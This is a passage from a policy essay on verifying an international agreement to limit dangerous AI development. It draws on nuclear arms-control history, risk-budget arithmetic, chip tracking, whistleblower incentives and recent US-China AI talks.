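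A sceptic who thinks a race carries a risk of 0.4 per cent should also use a small p, so the residual risk under an agreement would be tiny. But the agreement could then remove very little danger, and it would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own draft would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, might leak sensitive information through inspections, and could open some paths to authoritarian rule. They still recommend it because they think racing is worse.

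So a covert project can be unacceptable even though an agreement that might miss it is worth signing. Once monitors have found a project, though, a government has little room to tolerate it, far less than Washington had with the Krasnoyarsk radar. If p is 20 per cent, leaving a known project alone until it crosses the threshold means accepting a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, twenty times the risk budget for the whole decade.

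### The case against any avoidable risk

Many people will find it repellent to set an acceptable level of risk for human extinction. Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", and point out that governments routinely impose strict safeguards, such as those in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A stricter view is that no avoidable risk of extinction is acceptable, however small.

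There are good arguments against accepting a 1 per cent chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Almost none of those people would have had a say. A risk of 1 per cent per decade also adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century. And officials given a risk budget might stop improving the monitoring once they were within it.

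The strict view seems right that governments should not accept avoidable risk. If they could cut u further at a modest cost, leaving it where it was would be hard to defend, whatever limit they had agreed on. But a government cannot avoid the risk by refusing to sign, because a race without an agreement would be more dangerous. Even someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad should prefer a 10.5 per cent chance of it to a 20 per cent chance. The build-up of risk over a century is a better reason to use the time an agreement provides to make AI safer, which would lower p, than to reject the agreement.

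### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and disagreed over how much uncertainty about violations to accept. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Moscow thought the inspectors would spy. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States had suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963. The Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

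A misunderstanding had made the gap harder to close. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department history, Soviet officials believed that in two informal conversations without an interpreter, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept the supposed offer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a Soviet official later told the American editor Norman Cousins that Khrushchev was convinced three inspections and three automatic seismic stations would fully satisfy the Americans.

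Daley observes that each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. American records support this. According to notes by the CIA's director, John McCone, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected about 60 suspicious tremors a year and thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, would have accepted six. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), Foster conceded that the Soviets could probably hide one test or a few, but expected that a series long enough to be useful would be discovered. McCone disagreed, and thought careful planners could spread a useful series over several sites without getting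 caught.

Foster's distinction greatly changes the numbers. Suppose the Soviets had hidden six tests among 60 suspicious tremors in one year. Inspecting seven of the tremors at random would have given a 54 per cent chance of visiting the site of at least one test, and inspecting three would have given a 28 per cent chance. If they had hidden only one test, the chances would have been 12 and 5 per cent.

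McNamara had listed four requirements for catching a violation: instruments had to register the explosion, officials had to pick it out from the other tremors, the inspection area had to include the test site, and inspectors had to find evidence there. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Colonel Smith estimated the overall chance of discovering a violation for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It was 1 in 100 with five inspections a year and fairly conservative assumptions, and 3 in 100 with six inspections and fairly liberal assumptions. If the chance rises in proportion to the number of inspections, the four inspections in dispute between Moscow and Washington would have added only one or two percentage points.

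Smith had heard colleagues argue that these low chances did not matter because secret underground tests could not change the military balance. If that was true, he wrote, there was no need for inspections at all. He preferred an uninspected moratorium, with the United States ready to resume testing, to a badly inspected ban that made people complacent. His worry about complacency applies to AI too, but his alternative applies less well, because staying ready to resume would mean keeping the chips, staff and models for a dangerous project available.

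In July, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections, according to a telegram from the American envoy Averell Harriman quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The two countries and Britain then agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground, where a ban would have needed inspectors. The dispute over the number of inspections may not have been decisive, because the two countries had also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Still, the final treaty allowed all underground tests, whereas under a full ban a few might have gone undetected. By August, American officials were preparing larger underground tests.

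An AI agreement that exempted whatever was hardest to verify would probably exempt small clusters and small-scale research, where a covert project would begin. It also could not rely on Foster's reasoning about a series of tests, since a single project might be enough for a catastrophe. However, an AI project has to stay hidden for months or years, which allows more time for detection than an underground explosion that is over in an instant.

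### How a demand for certainty can defeat an agreement

Krass, in the history of verification published by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, and that governments have to negotiate the answer for each agreement. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, says disputes about whether a treaty is verifiable come largely from different assumptions about the other side's motives, the military usefulness of cheating and the scope for responding. In the AI calculation, motives affect q and the scope for responding affects R, while p plays much of the role that military usefulness played in the nuclear debate.

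In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) argues that people also use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want. In this account, governments reach agreement when the important players at home and abroad want one and believe that workable verification will not be too burdensome. Opponents can prevent an agreement by making the real difficulties of verification worse. The Reagan administration eventually said that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily, which suggests that better seismometers would not have changed its position.

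In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) studied the talks between 1982 and 1990 on verifying two other limits on nuclear explosions, one of which was the threshold treaty that Reagan had accused Moscow of violating. They found that the talks produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance, but that people also misused technical arguments for political ends.

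Daley applies Gallagher's work to AI. One example is cavity decoupling, which means setting off a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. It was a real way to cheat, but whether it would work in practice depended on the geology, how well the cheater could dig the cavity and contain the blast, and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects similar arguments over limits on training compute, where some objections will concern real defects and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

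The argument about accidents makes the two kinds of objection harder to tell apart. A senator who sincerely puts p at 40 per cent has good reason to insist on much stricter monitoring than the nuclear treaties had, and may sound like one who wants no treaty. It would help to ask both what detection rate would satisfy them. Someone who wants an agreement should be able to name a figure and stick to it when engineers reach it, unless new evidence changes q, p or T. If the only acceptable figure is 100 per cent, no treaty will pass, since u never reaches zero at any detection rate.

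Delaying a treaty to get better verification also adds risk. If a race carries a 20 per cent risk over ten years, spread evenly, five years of it carry about 11 per cent. Suppose a government spends those five years racing while it negotiates a system that cuts the residual risk under the treaty from 1 to 0.1 per cent per decade. The better system reduces risk by only 0.9 percentage points a decade, so the treaty would have to last more than a century to make up for the delay. The government would do better to sign early and improve the monitoring later.

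More intrusive monitoring can also make a treaty harder to accept. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Daley thinks this problem is acute in AI. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how it connects them and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

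Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. This leaves more doubt about compliance, and politicians on the other side cite that doubt to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools can speed up the loop, because software that finds a forbidden training run in a mass of data can also find other secrets there, including in records a rival stored years earlier.

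To slow it down, Daley suggests giving monitors only the information that bears on compliance, in a form that lets the inspected country check what the monitors have collected and kept. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. Governments should also test claims about possible cheating before they commit to positions, using assumptions agreed in advance, independent repetition and published uncertainty ranges. Daley expects this to make it harder to manufacture a new technical controversy whenever a deal is close, but not to remove politics from the question. In the risk budget, these tests could narrow the dispute about h. They would do much less to narrow the dispute about p, because p depends on AI systems that nobody has built.

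### Could AI verification reach that standard?

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) examines whether governments have demanded stricter verification for deadlier weapons. If so, one might expect them to do the same for AI. The paper uses Uppsala University data on 31 arms control agreements and scores each from 0 to 100 for how intensively it provides for verification. The score is based on six features, including the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones.

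The exceptions were large. START I scored 59 and the INF Treaty 54, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the deadliest weapons ever made, scored only 19. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory, scored 36, above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these cases better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each insist on thorough checks because both had equally much to gain from them. Agreements among many countries tended to have weaker checks.

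The scores are based on what treaties provide for, with weights the researchers chose, so a treaty with twice the score does not necessarily catch twice as many cheaters. The data still give reason to doubt that governments will verify an AI agreement strictly just because the danger is great. Wan and colleagues expect oversight of frontier AI to stay selective and fairly unintrusive without strong political pressure for more. The pattern is more encouraging for a deal that starts with the United States and China, if the two are matched evenly enough to want the same access.

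Mauricio Baker is more optimistic about what is technically possible. In his 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, he found that the problems of checking AI chips are manageable with enough preparation. For example, data centre owners worry about exposing secrets, but the superpowers agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The preparation would have to include developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without revealing private data.

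Baker also reviewed the record of nuclear verification and found that the strongest systems for inspecting civilian nuclear programmes, limiting American and Soviet arsenals and monitoring test bans had no known major failures. Baker presumably counts the 72 SS-23s in Eastern Europe as a minor failure. Earlier and weaker systems did worse. International inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. In every known case, the secret programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

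This record is good, but it is too short to show that verification could meet the AI budget. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each of the strongest systems. If a system has caught three cheaters out of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would have to catch 17 out of 17 to show that it misses fewer than one in six, and about 180 out of 180 to show fewer than one in 60. It is also unknown how many violations the nuclear systems missed, since a successful cheater would not appear in the count.

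Baker's comparison is also limited to training on large numbers of specialised chips, which leaves out small-scale research and any method that can run on ordinary hardware. Within those limits, Baker makes a good case that AI verification could become about as good as the best nuclear verification. That would probably satisfy someone who puts p at 5 per cent and can therefore accept missing two dangerous projects in three, but someone who puts p at 40 per cent would need evidence that can't be found in the nuclear record.

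All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and international inspectors started with research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a country. Baker recommends the same approach for AI, starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. The nuclear powers had plenty of time for this. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a complete test ban before governments adopted them in a treaty. Daley thinks AI verification cannot take that long, and wants government agencies, companies and independent scientists to begin short rounds of testing now, before there is a treaty to verify.

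## What would verification have to do differently?

If the main danger is an accident, monitors have to find much smaller violations than they do under nuclear treaties, and find them earlier, even at undeclared sites. They also need help from people inside a project, who will probably be the first to know when something goes wrong.

### Finding a project before it has a model

Monitors need to discover a forbidden AI training run before it ends, and preferably before it begins, because inspectors who seized a finished model could never be sure they had every copy. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the Soviet Union could destroy missiles years after building them, while inspectors counted the wreckage.

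*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors might check known data centres for forbidden training runs. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They would exclude sites too small for a large training run and check what the others were doing. Each operator would keep a register of its chips' work and show that the chip-hours not accounted for were too few for a forbidden run. To test the register, inspectors could re-run some of the declared jobs and compare the results.

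Monitors would not have to re-run many jobs. If an operator has falsified 1 per cent of its jobs, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one falsified job (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Gaps in the register are a bigger problem. On the earlier assumption about useful speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100e does about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If monitors can account for 99 per cent of that, the unexplained 1 per cent is 10²⁴ FLOP, which equals the training limit in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues.

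Governments could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. To train a large model together, many groups would have to keep exchanging corrections to its settings. If the model has a trillion settings and each correction takes one byte, sending a full set at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. Answering users' questions in text needs far less link capacity, so lawful work could continue. A cheater would respond by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often, and researchers are already developing ways to do both.

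Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in. Re-running jobs is further off because it needs computing equipment that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors already use a standard based on hazard instead of the military balance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing and stay the same however many weapons other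 countries have.

The superpowers considered a much looser standard for each other than the IAEA's, which aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity" of plutonium. Under the 1980s proposal to end production for weapons, a cheater could have made 125 times that amount, or a tonne, each year without being reliably detected.

The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a violation. These are based on the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built the necessary factories, tested its methods and made all the other parts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. Inspectors therefore have to check separated plutonium more often than natural uranium, because it can be converted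 faster.

An AI agreement could use the same approach. The right-hand column below assumes a cheater with 100,000 H100e and a system that takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train.

| Nuclear starting material | Conversion time | Possible AI counterpart | Time to a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | Weights of a finished dangerous model | Hours or days |
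| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Weights of a model that needs 1 per cent more training | 29 days |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | Chips alone | 8 years |

If stopping a project takes six months, as in the earlier examples, no inspection schedule is frequent enough for the cases in the first two rows. Governments would have to respond faster or keep cheaters from getting the weights of lawful models. Guarding those weights is therefore as important to an AI agreement as guarding separated plutonium is to a nuclear one.

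### Why the AI number is harder to set

An AI significant quantity would be the smallest number of chips that might be enough to train a dangerous system. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the earlier figures for a one-year AI project ranged from about 8,000 to 790,000 H100e, depending on where the danger threshold lies.

The limit would also go out of date. At the faster of the two rates of improvement considered earlier, a limit of 8,000 chips would have to fall to about 800 after five years. Each reduction would bring more buildings under inspection and probably start another political fight. Negotiators could avoid some of these fights by having the limit fall automatically every year unless both sides agreed to keep it unchanged.

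Even with the right number, inspectors could lose track of chips a few at a time. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from protracted diversion in small amounts. Its glossary lists ways to hide either kind, such as exaggerating losses, borrowing material from another site during an inspection and replacing real fuel with dummies. A chip owner could try all of these. Suppose a country has declared 2 million chips and 5 per cent of them break each year. Reporting another 10,000 as broken would raise the total from 100,000 to 110,000, which might not look suspicious. Inspectors would need to examine the broken chips, watch someone destroy them, and sometimes count the chips at several sites on the same day.

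### Looking for what nobody has declared

After its inspectors missed undeclared nuclear work in some countries, the IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. If inspectors find no sign of diversion or hidden work, the IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

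Monitors of an AI agreement would need to look for undeclared work from the beginning. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas a cheater could split its training among many ordinary-looking buildings. When chips go missing, monitors at least know there is something to look for. Tracking does not help with chips that disappeared before it began.

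*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that governments and companies are obeying a ban on dangerous research. Eight concern covert projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers first and suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. The other methods include spying, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, lie detection and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project. Leaders could also declare publicly that joining such a project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it, though Scher acknowledges that this is not verification in the usual sense.

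The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5 per cent chance of informing in any year. If a project employs 200 people for two years, the chance that nobody informs is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. That is within the earlier budget, which let monitors miss one dangerous project in six. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance that nobody informs rises to 82 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because a careful sponsor would also choose loyal people.

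None of these methods would reliably find the smallest research groups. Scher describes a cluster of about eight H100s as "effectively undetectable". A ban might still discourage most people who would otherwise use such a cluster. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10 per cent of its former level, but calls this speculative.

### Checking safety as well as size

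Two projects with the same number of chips can have very different accident risks. If an agreement allows some advanced development to continue, monitors should check how carefully developers work as well as how much computing power they use.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests requiring developers to keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, describes a rule that developers must test each frontier model for its ability to help people obtain weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Monitors would have to confirm that the model tested was the one the developer went on to use. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes records that nobody could alter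 unnoticed, showing which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

Somebody also has to read such records in time, which OpenAI did not do during the attack on Hugging Face. A rule can also fail to make AI systems safe even when developers obey it. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to other researchers and say choosing them remains difficult.

A covert project would escape these checks, though it might copy safety methods that lawful developers had published. In the earlier formula for residual risk, halving p reduces risk as much as halving the share of projects that monitors miss. But a government that thinks the work has become safer is more willing to start it, which could cancel some of the benefit.

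### Agreeing on the response beforehand

The Krasnoyarsk radar stood for six years while the US and Soviet governments argued about it. An AI agreement could avoid such a delay by setting out what happens after a suspected violation. For example, the suspected government might have two days to explain and a week to shut down the site and admit inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent. Scher notes that any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can also treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so a government would gain less from keeping inspectors out.

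Agreeing on the response matters even more because most alarms may be false. Suppose 2,000 buildings worldwide could hold 10,000 AI chips, and two of them contain covert projects. Each year, a monitoring method flags 90 per cent of the buildings with covert projects and 1 per cent of the others. It would produce about 20 false alarms and 1.8 real ones, so only about one in 12 would be real. If monitors acted only when a second, independent and equally accurate method flagged the same building, about nine in ten of the alarms they acted on would be real, but they would catch 81 per cent of covert projects instead of 90.

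A single alarm should therefore lead to steps that governments can easily reverse. If computing time costs $2 per chip per hour, switching off 10,000 chips for two weeks costs about $6.7 million. The parties could compensate an innocent owner for that loss, whereas a mistaken missile strike might start a war.

Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. That is sensible for sanctions or the destruction of chips. But if a cheater's ally could also block the first inspection, the project might finish before the parties agreed to inspect it. It would be safer to let a single party order an inspection and require wider agreement for anything harsher.

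In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think nobody can yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies. They think it might be possible in five years, given serious effort.

### Making it safe to confess

Monitors may learn of a loss of control too late unless the people responsible report it, but the sponsor of a covert project would have the same reason to stay silent as the Soviet government had after Sverdlovsk. A promise of leniency would therefore need definite terms. For example, a government that reported a dangerous accident immediately could get technical assistance and a guarantee that nobody would use the report to justify an attack.

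The nearest existing proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concerns accidents in general. It would bring together technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from both countries, and would include consultations after an incident. It borrows part of its structure from existing talks between the two countries' armed forces. Regular contact could help officials recognise a real warning, but the dialogue would cover only what each government chose to report.

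A government might also want to abandon a covert project before anything goes wrong, perhaps because its engineers have become frightened of it. If confessing brings the same punishment as getting caught, the government may as well continue. But an overly generous amnesty would encourage cheating.

Gan's earlier example shows how narrow the range can be. A country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from being caught. Suppose that halfway through a project, the cheater learns whether its chance of staying hidden is 90 or 10 per cent, each equally likely at the start. If it continues, it can expect 2.98 in the first case and 1.22 in the second. The average is 2.1, which is less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement, so it does better by never starting.

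An amnesty has to be worth more than 1.22 to persuade the unlucky cheater to confess. But if it is worth more than about 2.0, a government can average more than 2.5 by starting a project, continuing if its prospects are good and confessing if they are not. The terms should therefore be clearly better than getting caught and clearly worse than having obeyed. For instance, a government that confessed might avoid sanctions but lose the hidden chips and accept extra inspections for years.

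Libya's experience shows that such a bargain is possible and why a leader might distrust it. In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up a secret nuclear weapons programme that violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States later lifted most of its sanctions. In 2011 Libyan rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, who had made the deal. The agreement had not promised to keep Gaddafi in power, but other rulers could conclude that giving up a weapons programme was dangerous.

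### What the current designs cover

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips to record either the data passing between them or physical signs such as power consumption. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The human layers are closest to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

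The six layers of verification are meant to work largely independently, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. If each missed half of all violations, all six together would miss 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. But a covert site filled with old or smuggled chips would have neither approved security features nor monitoring devices. Only the three human layers would remain, and together they would miss 12.5 per cent. Even that figure assumes that the three layers fail independently, but a small, loyal staff would make all of them less effective. The design also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

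Eight of Scher's 28 methods target covert projects. Most of the other 20 concern known companies and declared chips, or keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but some could still expose hidden work indirectly. For example, if a company's model suddenly became more capable than its declared research could explain, inspectors would have a reason to ask where the improvement came from.

Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules for computing in data centres after five years of serious effort, but not today. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that methods improve rapidly and that developers lose almost no efficiency when they split training among many sites. Their main scheme would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and use a separate computing centre that both sides had checked. Their conclusion is encouraging for declared sites,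 but governments would still have to find undeclared ones.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, is the newest of these studies and has both Chinese and Western authors. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another country could check. It considers three approaches, which rely on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that some of the available methods are more mature than others. A government can make a specific claim about a data centre it has declared, but proving that it has no others is much harder.

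| Method | Ready now? | Could it reveal a covert project? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Yes, if inspectors have access | Only by showing that chips are missing |
| Security features in chips | Not against a determined state | Only if the project's chips have them |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | No | Not at an undeclared site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes, but nobody knows how often |
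| National intelligence | Yes | Yes, but nobody knows how often |
| Inspections on demand | The legal model exists | Yes, once someone suspects a site |

The methods most likely to find a covert project are thus mostly old, and they need trained investigators and political backing more than new technology. No study has measured whether these methods could meet the detection rates calculated earlier.

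### Secrets, suspicion and privacy

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes computing methods that could make inspections of declared sites less useful to spies. The inspected country runs agreed software on its private data and shows the other side only the result, with proof that it used the right software and data. Monitors could learn, without seeing the model, that a training run stayed below the limit. Both sides still have to trust the hardware, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheater who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip report a false location.

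Inspectors who visit a suspected covert site need only determine whether the building contains thousands of AI chips. Ten thousand H100s and their cooling draw roughly 10 to 15 megawatts, so inspectors could start by checking the electricity supply. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and an AI agreement could do the same as long as the covers could not conceal a whole room of chips. Military bases would remain difficult, since a rival might invent a suspicion just to get inside.

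Individuals would bear much of the burden. Scher lists software that watches researchers' work devices as one method, and warns that some of the methods listed may prove undesirable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI research. If 30,000 of them took a polygraph test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest people, about 1,500 innocent people would come under suspicion. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so the real error rate could be higher.

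Baker and colleagues try to limit the intrusion by exempting smaller computing projects. But the risk of accidents is a reason to monitor these projects too, because they become dangerous as methods improve. Governments may eventually be able to monitor AI systems that do research instead of human researchers, which Scher thinks would raise fewer moral and legal objections. However, AI systems are easier to copy and hide than people.

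### Talks between Washington and Beijing

For now, the United States and China are discussing far less than this. Talks on AI safety were one of the main results of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that export controls on chips were not part of the discussion.

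Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit later that month without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

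Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *BigGo Finance's US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. The United States tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. *AsiaOne's Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the leaders agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI.

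These are mostly agreements to talk, warn each other and observe broad principles, and they fall far short of letting inspectors into a data centre. A warning channel would still help with accidents at lawful companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face, even if no covert project used it. Officials who had exchanged minor reports would also be better prepared for a serious one.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", a modest approach that need not wait for a treaty. China already has rules to build on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes its compulsory registration and testing of AI models, but advises the United States not to copy Chinese regulation. Domestic rules like these would give each country inspectors who knew what to look for, though they would not uncover a secret government project.

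Both governments could also prepare for stricter checks without promising to accept them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Each side could let the other test monitoring devices on a few chips at a site with no military work, and invite specialists to try to defeat the devices. Recording where new chips go is more urgent, because chips that disappear now may already be in a covert data centre when a treaty begins.

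Small steps could make leaders complacent, as Colonel Smith feared poor inspections of nuclear tests would. To avoid that, officials should say plainly that a warning channel cannot detect a covert project. Waiting for a treaty would also leave engineers with methods that nobody had tried against a real opponent.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent for rivals working on verification together. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974 but still unratified, entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules.
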